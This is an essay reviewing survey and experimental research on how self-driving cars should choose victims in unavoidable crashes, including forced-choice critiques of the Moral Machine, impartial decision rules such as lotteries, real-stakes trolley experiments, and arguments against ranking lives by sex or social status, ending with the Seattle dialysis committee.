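Those 238 students could say that a victim's race or sex should not count, but visitors to the Moral Machine faced a forced choice, in which they could only pick which group would die. The psychologists Bigman and Gray suspected that the forced choice had created much of the apparent wish to rank lives. When they added a third answer, nearly everyone declined to rank men and women, and large majorities declined to rank people by fitness or status. People were more divided about age and about pedestrians who break the law.

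### Adding a third answer

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray recruited American and British samples that roughly matched each country's adults in age, sex and ethnicity. After excluding everyone who failed an attention check, they had 2,352 participants. Each answered eight general questions about how to programme self-driving cars, one for each feature in the Moral Machine except species, instead of judging crash scenes in which several features changed at once. For 1,129 participants, each question had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

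When participants had to save either men or women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but when they could also choose to treat the sexes equally, 97.9 per cent did so. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so both groups presumably held much the same views, and only about 2 per cent of the first group would have wanted a victim's sex to count. About 85 per cent of the first group therefore picked women although they would have preferred to treat the sexes equally. Because a forced choice registers even a very slight preference, it made a slight preference for saving women look like a near-consensus.

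Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's, but the preferences match only in direction, not in size. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the Moral Machine's worldwide AMCE for sex as 0.12, so visitors spared the female group only about 56 per cent of the time. Moral Machine visitors who didn't care about sex could decide by the crossing signal or by whether the car had to swerve, while Bigman and Gray's participants had only sex to decide by.

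The pattern for age was similar but weaker. With two options, 96.1 per cent saved children rather than elderly people. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, 77.3 per cent chose it, 22.2 per cent still saved the children and 0.5 per cent saved the elderly. The number of victims was the only feature for which equal treatment was not the most common answer. Sixty per cent wanted the car to save more people, and 39.7 per cent wanted it to treat the larger and smaller groups equally. The latter answer is ambiguous, because treating five people and one person "equally" could mean ignoring the size of the groups or giving every life the same weight, which would favour the five.

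Another weakness of the third answer was that it didn't mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die if the car treated everyone equally. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third answer said the car should decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman.

| Feature | "Treat equally" (first study) | Kill and save without considering the feature (second study) |
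|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Fitness | Most common answer | 88.8% |
| Status | Most common answer | 84.7% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Obeying the law | Most common answer | At most 46.9% |
| Number of people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

(The supplement to the paper prints the results for numbers in the second study the wrong way round, as Bigman confirmed to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair.)

With the new wording, 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. This was the only one of the five personal features that a majority wanted the car to consider. It is also the only one that concerns what a victim has done, and a pedestrian who crosses on red may have helped to cause the crash.

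In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only structural features, and the other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9 per cent chose the first car. But they had to accept or reject the personal features all together. Someone who wants a car to spare children but strongly objects to it sparing the rich would probably choose the first car. The study therefore doesn't show that nine in ten people want age ignored. In the second study, 38.8 per cent had wanted the car to save the young.

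Bigman and Gray also imagine that the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, they argue, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted self-driving cars to discriminate by race. They think the same goes for sex, age and class. The comparison works well for sex, since hardly anyone ranked men and women when they could avoid it, but less well for age, because a substantial minority still preferred the young.

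### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that "treat equally" sounds attractive because it hides the killing. They argued that it would be just as accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They considered the second study's wording to be halfway between these descriptions, and noted that even that wording had reduced the equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

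The wording may not explain all of that drop, because the second study used a different sample, made up entirely of Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk. The majority view also stayed the same on most personal features, and support for ignoring a victim's sex fell by only five points. The objection is strongest for age, where support fell by 16 points, and for obeying the law, where the majority view reversed.

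The team also pointed out that Moral Machine visitors could ignore age. At least two features differed in every dilemma, so a visitor could always decide by another. If millions had done this consistently, age would have come last among the nine preferences instead of third. Its third place rules out nearly everyone having ignored age but, as the earlier calculation showed, about half of visitors could have.

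The reply's best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each feature. The slider for age had a picture of a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted age ignored could put it in the middle. No text described the middle position, so nobody could have chosen it for its pleasant wording. The team analysed the settings of 585,531 visitors.

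On four sliders, the most common setting favoured one side: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people who cross legally over those who don't. On another four, for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, the most common setting was the middle. These eight results agree fairly well with the dilemmas, in which the first four preferences were strong and the other four weak. Social status was the exception, because visitors favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but the most common slider setting treated high and low status equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

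However, the website set each slider's starting position from the visitor's own answers to the dilemmas, so anyone who had spared the young would find the age slider already set towards saving them. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict decisions they had just made. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis for each slider using only the visitors who had moved it, and found the same pattern. That only partly answers the concern, because a visitor can move a slider towards the middle and still stop short of it. The status result is more reassuring, because equality was the most common final setting even though those sliders also started from positions based on biased answers. A wish to be consistent was therefore not strong enough to preserve every preference.

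Some of the remaining disagreement about age may come from the answers each study allowed. A visitor who wanted to give children a slight advantage could set the slider just off centre. Among Bigman and Gray's participants, someone with the same view would have had to choose between ignoring age and always killing the elderly. Awad and colleagues also suggest that people may not have settled preferences on these matters yet, in which case each method would bring out different parts of their muddled opinions.

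### Outrage at deliberate targeting

People can dislike a policy that matches their own forced choices. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara examined how angry people become at cars with different policies. According to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), participants were morally outraged by cars programmed to deliberately kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when they did not favour that group. Cars that chose their victims at random provoked less outrage.

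So a person who saves the child in a forced choice may still be furious with a manufacturer whose software targets pensioners. The Moral Machine team wants to know the public's preferences partly to avoid crashes that "ethically offend the public and derail the industry". But if manufacturers need to avoid public anger, they can't simply programme cars to follow the majority's forced choices.

### How many people would toss a coin?

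Drawing lots is the most familiar way to treat people alike when not everyone can be saved. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) tested how many people would choose it even though it would harm more people on average. Students in a German laboratory earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. A decider then had to cancel the earnings of either one other student or two. The decider could also let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability.

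Sacrificing the one student does the least damage, since with the random draw an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 students lose their money. Yet of the 50 deciders whose choices had real consequences, 46 per cent chose the draw and 48 per cent sacrificed the one student. When the losses were imaginary, 34.6 per cent of 52 deciders chose the draw and 55.8 per cent sacrificed the one. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that the draw is especially appealing when the stakes are real, but a gap of 11 points between two groups of about 50 could easily be chance.

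Deciders might have used the computer draw to avoid responsibility. They knew in advance that they would find out who had lost the money even if they used it. To see whether the draw also had moral appeal, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the decider who had used the draw, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to the one who had sacrificed a single student. This shows that many people respect the choice to use a draw, though the deciders may have made it to avoid responsibility.

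A further study gave Americans two stories about machines that make life-and-death decisions. In one, a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, and 30.6 per cent of 389 people wanted it to choose at random. In the other, an algorithm had to send the only available specialist either to a patient of 50 with a 75 per cent chance of survival or to a patient of 59 with an 85 per cent chance, and 51.1 per cent of 372 people wanted a random choice. People therefore seem more willing to leave the decision to chance when one life is at stake on each side and one patient is younger but the other is more likely to survive. But the stories also differ in other ways, and the hospital one mentioned COVID-19 while the pandemic was still going on.

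People may also think a random choice is the fairest without preferring it. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but they saw random decisions as the most just.

### Impartiality does not tell a car what to do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman separate impartiality from the decision rule, which a preference for "equal treatment" combines. They take impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert and define it only by what must not influence a choice. The decision rule then determines what the car does. Bigman is refining the "equality" of his earlier paper.

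Three situations show how much depends on the rule. In the third, a mother and her child are in front of the car. If the car stays on course, it will kill both. If it swerves left, it will kill only the child, and if it swerves right, only the mother.

| Decision rule | Woman ahead, man to the side | Three people ahead, one to the side | Mother and child ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | The woman dies | The three die | Both die |
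| Draw lots among all options | Each has an even chance | Even chance that one dies or three die | One chance in three that both die |
| Save more people | No answer | The one dies | Swerve, but either way |
| Alternate from crash to crash | Depends on the last crash | Depends on the last crash | Depends on the last crash |

All four rules are impartial. Staying on course kills the woman because of where she is standing, and it would have killed the man if they had changed places. But it doesn't give them an equal chance, so anyone who thinks equality requires equal chances would object. The case of the mother and child shows that one rule may not be enough. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining two rules, so that the car first rules out the option that needlessly kills both people and then draws lots between the remaining two options.

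De Freitas and Cikara concluded from the outrage study that people prefer random choice to deliberate selection. Based on the distinction, Paulo and colleagues think the participants may have accepted randomness because it was the only impartial policy available, not because they particularly liked it.

To test this, they recruited 102 people online in November 2023 and asked each of them nine questions. In each question, a self-driving car had to run over one of two people: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third answer (inaction, random choice or alternation). The answers were explicit about the killing. For example, the alternation answer stated that the car would sometimes kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person.

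| Questions | Share choosing the impartial answer |
|---|---|
| Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Child or elderly person | 41.2% |
| Inaction as the third answer | 76.1% |
| Random choice as the third answer | 67.0% |
| Alternation as the third answer | 61.1% |

People chose the impartial answer in 68.1 per cent of cases overall. This result is hard to explain by soothing wording, and it supports Bigman and Gray's main point about sex and status. The status question was also a demanding test, because a doctor not only has higher standing but is also useful to other people. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that some would call it impartial to save the doctor for everyone's benefit, but their stricter definition excludes that.

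Inaction was the most popular rule, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The paper suggests that it appeals to people because nobody deliberately decides to kill anyone. Some participants may therefore have chosen it because they disliked acting (omission bias) rather than because they cared about impartiality. But most people also accepted random choice and alternation, which do require the car to act, so omission bias can't explain the whole result. Participants also never chose between the rules directly. Each rule was offered only alongside the two options of naming a victim, so the results show how often people preferred each rule to naming a victim, not which rule they would pick from a list.

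Newer evidence favours drawing lots. In *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (2026), Matros, Bilen and Matros report three experiments on crashes that set a car's passengers against pedestrians. They found robust support for giving both sides an equal chance of survival, even when they changed the wording or offered other rules based on chance. The victims differed in location, not personal characteristics, so the result doesn't contradict the preference for inaction when the choice is between, say, a man and a woman. People may want different rules for different crashes. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, sees a practical advantage in drawing lots, because buyers who would refuse a car that was certain to sacrifice them might accept one that gave them a chance of survival.

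### Why age is the exception

Age was the only feature in the 2025 study for which most answers specified a victim, and 58.8 per cent were for saving the child. Support for ignoring age had been 77.3 per cent in Bigman and Gray's first study and 61.1 per cent in their second. Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the questions, because Bigman and Gray offered equality in general terms, while the newer study offered specific rules and their consequences.

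That can only be part of the explanation, because the same change applied to the questions about sex. Between Bigman and Gray's first study and the 2025 one, support for impartiality fell by 36 points for age but by only eight for sex. The most likely reason is that people are willing to defend a preference for the young, for example by pointing to the years a child has left or has not yet had, but few would defend a preference for women in the same way. The British ventilator survey by Wilkinson and colleagues supports this, since most respondents preferred a much younger patient even though they could have chosen to toss a coin.

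The 48-point gap between age and sex is far larger than chance would produce among 102 people, so the sample is large enough to show that people treat the two differently. But it is too small to show that most people want age to count. The nine questions yielded 918 answers, but each person's answers tend to be similar, so the margin of error for the age figure could be almost ten points either way. The true share choosing impartiality might be anywhere from about 32 to 51 per cent, even if the participants were typical of the public, which an online panel of this size can't guarantee.

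All of these studies of self-driving cars also compared children or babies with elderly people, the widest age gap available. In the ventilator survey, most people chose to toss a coin when the patients were only a year apart. Someone who would have a car spare a child rather than a pensioner may not want it to compare the ages of two adults.

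## Do answers to dilemmas predict what people do?

The victims in nearly all of these surveys were imaginary. When psychologists at Ghent University gave students a dilemma about mice that seemed real, the students' earlier answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict which of them would act. Later experiments with people at risk instead of mice did find a link between answers and actions, though not a strong one. Preferences between victims of different ages change less from one method to another, but the evidence for this comes from simulated roads.

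### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards.

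Another 83 students from the same pool read a description of the room and said what they would do. Thirty-four per cent said they would let the current reach the five mice, but only 16 per cent of the students in the room did. Greene's dual-process account suggests that the share should have been higher in the room, since a live mouse should arouse more emotion than one described in writing and make people more reluctant to harm it.

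The students in the room had also rated ten ordinary dilemmas on a five-point scale a week or two earlier. With each extra point of approval for sacrificing the few, the odds of choosing to shock the single mouse rose by a factor of 2.14 in the imaginary version and 1.35 in the real one. Only the increase in the imaginary version was statistically significant, so Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict behaviour.

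That conclusion is too strong for the data. The published test statistics imply that the real figure plausibly lies between about 0.7 and 2.7. That range includes 2.14, and chance could easily explain the gap between the two figures. Only about 30 students chose not to spare the five mice, so it is hard to tell what set them apart. Bostyn and colleagues also calculated that the data favour "no link" over a link by 5.6 to 1. But their calculation allowed for very large effects, which biases the comparison towards "no link" if the true effect is modest.

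Some students also doubted that the shocks were real. On average, they put the chance that no shock would be delivered at 55 per cent. They still reported an average discomfort of 5.3 out of 7, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

The earlier ratings did predict how students felt about the decision. Those who had approved of sacrifice in the hypothetical dilemmas doubted their choice less and felt less uncomfortable about it, and if they pressed the button, they did so faster. Psychopathy was associated with approval of hypothetical sacrifice but had no detectable relation to the real choice. Bostyn and colleagues take this as a sign that people who pressed the button cared about the greater good. That interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on the same 30 or so students who didn't press.

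### When people stand to be hurt

Colman, Gold and Pulford had compared real and imaginary trolley problems before the mouse study, as they point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. In one of their experiments, participants could divert meals from some children in an orphanage to others, and their actions matched what people judged to be right.

Bostyn and other colleagues have since replaced the mice with people and the sham shocks with real ones. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants each had to decide whether to let two volunteers receive a painful but safe shock or redirect it to a third. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that participants could redirect the shock by walking up to the third person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder.

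The participants had answered a set of ordinary dilemmas two weeks earlier. Those answers predicted their behaviour "moderately", according to the paper, though Bostyn describes the connection in his essay as "only very modest". The mouse study, with a much smaller group of students, might well have missed such a connection.

The second study varied the volunteers' sex, which had no significant effect on the choice. But in the paid-shock task, people gave up more money to spare a woman pain than to spare a man. This may be because the paid-shock task had only one victim, whereas people in the second study could spare two volunteers instead of one, which is a reason to choose regardless of sex.

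Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain evenly. According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision was no guide at all to the second. That may sound odd if two thirds repeated themselves, but the two findings are compatible. Suppose that four in five people pick the more popular option each time, whatever they did before. The share who switch would then be:

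2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The participants' reasons were more varied than the usual two, counting victims and keeping rules. Some thought pain is easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone deserved protection. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim, and one said "fate has decided who was sitting where". Those who switched to even things out followed something like the alternation rule that Paulo and colleagues offered for self-driving cars. That motive can't arise in a single imaginary crash, because nobody in it has suffered before.

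### Money that saves lives

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) gave participants a choice with human lives at stake. They worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, where €380 pays to treat five patients, one of whom would otherwise be expected to die. The researchers had earmarked this sum for five patients in one state. Each participant could redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple it to treat 15 patients. Redirecting the money would therefore save, on average, three lives in the second state but lose one in the first.

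Of the participants whose choice was imaginary, 21 per cent refused to redirect the money, compared with 24 per cent of those whose choice had a one in ten chance of taking effect. That difference could easily be due to chance. The 23 decisions that took effect paid for the treatment of 265 people.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the mouse study. Redirecting a donation withholds help from five patients but does not attack them, so the choice is closer to Foot's scarce drug than to her tram. People who object to killing one person to save three might not object to treating 15 patients instead of five. Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, similarly doubts that the task captures Kant's moral theory, which the experiment was meant to contrast with a concern for consequences.

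The same 548 people, most of them students, also played other games in which a good result required doing something objectionable. In one, they could send €15 to a children's cancer charity by telling another player a lie that cost that player €2, and 39 per cent refused. In another, they could send the charity the same €15 by submitting the anonymous statement "I support the destruction of the environment", and 44 per cent refused. Choices in the tuberculosis dilemma correlated only weakly with choices in the lying game (0.16) and hardly at all with those in the other games (0.06 at most). Only the correlation with lying was statistically significant. A correlation of that size means that roughly 46 per cent of those who wouldn't redirect the donation told the lie, compared with about 65 per cent of those who would. Capraro cautions that this inconsistency may depend on which dilemmas the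 researchers picked.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) traced 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley questions four or five years earlier and gave them a version in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently saved the larger number in the imaginary version were more likely to do so again. Those who had failed to act when acting would have saved more people were also more likely to repeat that failure. The link was weaker, and might be due to chance, for people who had diverted the trolley when this did no good or made things worse. Losing a dollar is also much less serious than losing a life, and Dickinson suggests repeating the experiment with different stakes.

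Real stakes make a bigger difference when the person choosing has something to lose. In another version of Bénabou and colleagues' experiment, participants could either take money for themselves or pay for the tuberculosis treatment, and real consequences drastically changed what they did. In the paid-shock task from *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to hurt someone for real money than when they only imagined the choice. Answers about strangers on a track may therefore predict conduct better than answers about one's own sacrifices.

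### At the wheel of a virtual car

Because researchers can't stage a fatal crash, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, had 189 people in Germany steer a simulated car while wearing a headset. The car travelled through fog at a constant 36 kilometres an hour until figures appeared ahead, and the driver had four seconds to change lanes or stay put. The screen went black just before the impact. The figures were similar-looking men, except in tests of the effect of age.

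| The driver had to choose between | What drivers did |
|---|---|
| One adult and a group of two, four or six | 95.4% hit the one |
| A child and a standing adult or elderly person | About 90% saved the child |
| An adult and an elderly person | 72% saved the adult |
| A kneeling adult and a standing adult | 62% saved the kneeling adult |
| A child and a kneeling adult | 79% saved the child |
| A group on the road and one person on the pavement | About 90% drove onto the pavement |
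| Two people and a chasm | 52% drove into the chasm |
| Five or more people and a chasm | About 70% drove into the chasm |

The researchers included the kneeling man because a car would be more likely to hit his head. Drivers seem to have considered his greater risk of injury, which narrowed the child's advantage but didn't remove it.

The choices were still forced, because the driver had to hit somebody. Drivers who didn't care about age could stay in their lane, which the software chose at random, and would have saved the child half the time. By the calculation used earlier for the Moral Machine, at least about 80 per cent of drivers must have favoured saving the child. At least 44 per cent favoured saving the adult over the elderly person, so a majority may not have cared.

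Earlier virtual drives had given similar results. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, cite their own group's 2017 study, in which drivers strongly favoured humans over animals, and one by Faulhaber and colleagues, in which drivers favoured larger groups and younger people. They then tested whether using a headset changed people's choices. Eighty-five people chose between two individual victims, shown sometimes in a realistic street scene and sometimes as words on a grey background. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to answer, while the others used an ordinary screen and had no time limit.

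Participants made much the same choices throughout. Children survived in about 90 per cent of cases, women in about 60 per cent and elderly people in about 10 per cent. In a second study, elderly people survived more often in the street scene than in the text. The word "elderly" may draw attention only to age, or the virtual pensioners may have looked closer in age to the other adults. Some participants said they needed longer to tell pensioners from other adults in the street scene.

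Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality dilemmas measure much the same thing. Their evidence is stronger for sex than for age, where the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between headset and screen. In experiments with the classic trolley cases, however, people were more willing to sacrifice one person in virtual reality than on paper. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that this is because the classic cases bring a rule against killing into conflict with saving more lives, whereas in traffic dilemmas people mostly compare victims. If they are right, a person's preference for saving a child may carry over to new settings better than their willingness to push a man off a bridge. But nobody is in danger in virtual reality either, so these comparisons don't show whether people would act on their answers in a real emergency.

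### Under time pressure, and from the passenger's seat

In their second study, with 93 people, Sütfeld and colleagues gave participants only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds for some answers. This weakened the preference for the young and possibly the preference for women. Hurried drivers did not stay in their lane more often, so they weren't simply running out of time. They may have misread a figure, pressed the wrong button or not finished weighing up the choice. A limit of about four seconds had no clear effect, and most people with unlimited time had answered within that limit anyway.

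Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, found a larger effect of time pressure on a different question. Americans recruited online decided whether a self-driving car should kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. Those with five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5 per cent of cases, compared with 36.5 per cent for those with 30 seconds.

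The researchers weakened this result by excluding some participants based on how long they took to answer. They left out people in the five-second group who took longer than seven seconds, and people in the 30-second group who took less than that. This removed 198 of the 807 participants and partly undid the random assignment, since one group lost its slowest members and the other its quickest. The difference between the groups could therefore partly reflect how quickly people tend to decide, rather than how much time they were given. Later studies by the same team found the same pattern, but the doubt remains if they selected participants in the same way.

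Frank and colleagues also asked some participants to imagine being the passenger, others to imagine being the pedestrian, and the rest to imagine watching.

| Imagined role | Chose to sacrifice the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 22.8% |
| Observer | 30.7% |
| Passenger | 32.4% |

People favoured whichever side they imagined being on, but most of the difference came from those who imagined being pedestrians. Those who imagined being in the car differed from observers by less than two percentage points, and two thirds of them still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

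The drivers facing a chasm were similarly willing to give up their own lives. Bergmann and colleagues sorted them by how they behaved as the group on the road grew from two people to seven. Thirty-nine per cent always drove into the chasm, 20 per cent never did, and 17 per cent did so only once the group was large enough. The remaining 24 per cent followed no clear pattern. Bergmann and colleagues warn that the simulation may not have triggered the drivers' survival instincts. That seems likely, because the only consequence of driving into the chasm was a black screen.

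### Approving of one car and buying another

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to use them. But for themselves and their families, they preferred cars that would protect the people inside.

Bergmann and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if they all do. In a simple example, every unavoidable crash involves one passenger and five pedestrians, and everybody is equally likely to be any of the six.

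| What everybody buys | Deaths in each crash | Your risk of death if you are in one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that protect the passenger | 5 | 5 in 6 |
| Cars that save the larger number | 1 | 1 in 6 |

Everyone is safer if all cars save the larger number. But your own purchase changes only the crashes in which you are the passenger, and a car that protects its passenger saves you in those. That car is therefore safer for you whatever other people buy. If everyone buys one for this reason, everyone's risk rises from one in six to five in six.

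The real conflict is more complicated, partly because some people drive everywhere and seldom walk, so they would gain less from cars that protect pedestrians. Crashes also don't always involve one passenger and five pedestrians, and when the numbers are equal, the rule of saving more people doesn't determine whom to save. But the basic problem would remain as long as buyers can choose how much their car favors its passengers. Bergmann and colleagues worry that manufacturers would advertise passenger protection, or even sell more protective software to richer customers, and they argue for one rule that applies to all cars.

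A survey answer about which car someone would buy is also hypothetical. Respondents don't pay for a car, and real buyers might care more about price or might never find out how the software handles a rare crash. The 2016 finding therefore shows a difference between two hypothetical answers, one given when people judge a policy and the other when they think about their own families. What people actually buy could differ from both.

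### What the answers measure

The evidence on prediction looks contradictory partly because the experiments tested different things. Survey answers may accurately predict what share of people will make a choice but not which people, or they may predict individuals' choices fairly well but overstate how many would refuse. Bénabou and colleagues found that real consequences hardly changed the overall share. In Dickinson's study and the human-shock experiments, answers predicted individuals' choices to some extent.

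A person's answer to a trolley dilemma seems to be better evidence of how they judge that kind of dilemma than of their general moral outlook. People's sensitivity to consequences and to norms, as the CNI model measures it, was stable over a month, and Dickinson found some consistency in people's trolley answers after four years or more. But in the experiment by Bénabou and colleagues, people's trolley choices were only weakly related to whether they would lie for charity, and hardly related to what they did in the other games.

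Bialek (2019), in a commentary on the mouse study, rejects the view that imaginary dilemmas can teach us little. One reason to agree is that people judge others by their answers, and tend to think someone who refuses to sacrifice one person is more moral and trustworthy. Those judgments may be wrong. When Bénabou and colleagues gave participants €20 to divide between themselves and a charity, those who had refused to redirect the tuberculosis money donated about €6.50, 13 cents less than those who had redirected it.

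A frightened driver's reaction in four seconds also matters less for self-driving cars, because somebody has to write the car's rule in advance. A considered answer about what the car should do is closer to that task than a driver's swerve is. The purchase dilemma limits this defence, because people may endorse a rule for everyone and still be willing to pay to avoid it themselves.

None of these experiments with real stakes varied the victims' age or social standing. Shipwreck records include real deaths, but they can't show whether survivors lived because others chose to save them or because they were able to reach the boats. Little is known, then, about how far people would act on a preference for the young or for those of high status when a life is at stake.

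## What is wrong with ranking lives by sex or social contribution?

Most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys refused to rank lives by sex or status when they had another option. A majority can be wrong, so the refusal needs an argument. The usual one starts from the equal worth of every person:

1. Every person's life matters equally.
2. When not everyone can survive, a rule for choosing should respond only to the claims that the people in danger have because their lives matter.
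3. Neither sex nor social standing makes such a claim stronger or weaker.
4. So the rule should not favour anyone for their sex or social standing.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, so a defender of ranking must reject at least one of them.

### Testing the premises

Few people reject the first premise outright, but they understand it in different ways. Taurek explains it by contrasting people with objects. Someone rescuing things from a fire can sensibly take the most valuable ones. If an arm breaks off Michelangelo's *Pietà*, the loss falls on the people who admire the statue, but when a person loses an arm, it matters chiefly because that person will miss it. On this view it is a mistake to ask which of two people is more valuable, because the reason to rescue each of them is what that person stands to lose, and a homeless man's life is as important to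 him as an executive's is to her.

A utilitarian can accept the first premise and reject the second. If every life matters equally, so do the lives of a surgeon's future patients, and a rule based only on the people in danger leaves those patients out. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) suggests a possible reply on Taurek's behalf, which is that the strength of a claim to rescue should not depend on indirect effects, such as medical research a survivor might do.

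A case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm gives that reply some support. In it, you can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, argue that you should toss a coin. Choosing on the basis of the sore throat would be disrespectful, because it would deprive somebody of a 50 per cent chance of living, and they think no number of sore throats could outweigh that. Much of an executive's extra contribution to society, compared with a homeless man's, is closer to a cured sore throat than to a saved life. The surgeon is a harder case, because lives may depend on her. The second premise therefore looks secure when the benefits to outsiders are small, but open to dispute when they are large.

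The third premise is easiest to defend for sex. A man and a woman of the same age and health lose about the same by dying. Women live longer on average, but an average says little about two particular people, and a healthy man may well have more years left than a sick woman. If a homeless man has fewer years ahead of him than an executive, poverty may be the reason, and a rule that let him die on that account would make him pay for his poverty twice. (Age is harder, because it bears directly on how much a person has to lose.)

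### The Seattle committee

In the early 1960s, a hospital in Seattle began choosing patients partly by their social contribution. The physician Belding Scribner had found a way to connect people with kidney failure to an artificial kidney week after week, through a plastic tube left in the forearm. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and the hospital could take very few. Scribner (2002) recalled that a committee of physicians first decided who was medically and psychiatrically suitable. A second committee of seven anonymous people then chose among those who remained.

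An article in *Life* magazine (Alexander, 1962) made the second committee famous. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The doctors told them there were no guidelines, but advised them to turn away everyone over 45, who would be prone to other illnesses, and all children, partly because accepting children would mean rejecting parents. The members then listed the factors they would weigh, including age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and future potential. They also limited treatment to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped pay for the research.

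Alexander reconstructed, from the members' memories, one meeting at which five candidates were considered for two places. The banker raised the case of a housewife from Walla Walla, whose husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. One member pointed out that a chemist and an accountant were the best educated. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, which he took as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half the committee chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker, who had six.

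Some of these judgements had a medical purpose. A patient who gave up the strict diet would waste a place that could have saved someone else, and the labour leader wanted religious men with large families because he expected them to persevere. But Alexander reports no evidence that churchgoers persevered better, and the committee knew the candidates only from their doctors' written accounts, some of which were better written than others. The state official admitted that the members had been deciding "on a virtually intuitive basis".

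The reasons also conflicted. Some supported choosing the man who would contribute most if he lived, and others the man who would leave the greatest burden behind if he died. Alexander concluded sardonically that a candidate should father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few others were competing. According to the magazine Proto (2020), the committee's judgements favoured married white people with children and steady jobs. It quotes a 1968 law review's remark that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

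### Comparing people or drawing lots

In 1969 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended considering social contribution, though by a more orderly method than Seattle's. An essay on triage from Queensborough Community College describes the dispute that followed. Rescher argued that giving someone a scarce treatment is an investment by society, which may therefore consider the probable return. He listed five factors: the chance that treatment will succeed, life expectancy, family responsibilities, likely future contributions and past services. A committee would use them to narrow the field, and a lottery would choose among the remaining candidates. Rescher wanted the lottery because he thought any criteria would be imperfect, but he considered a purely random choice indefensible, since it ignores facts that deserve some weight.

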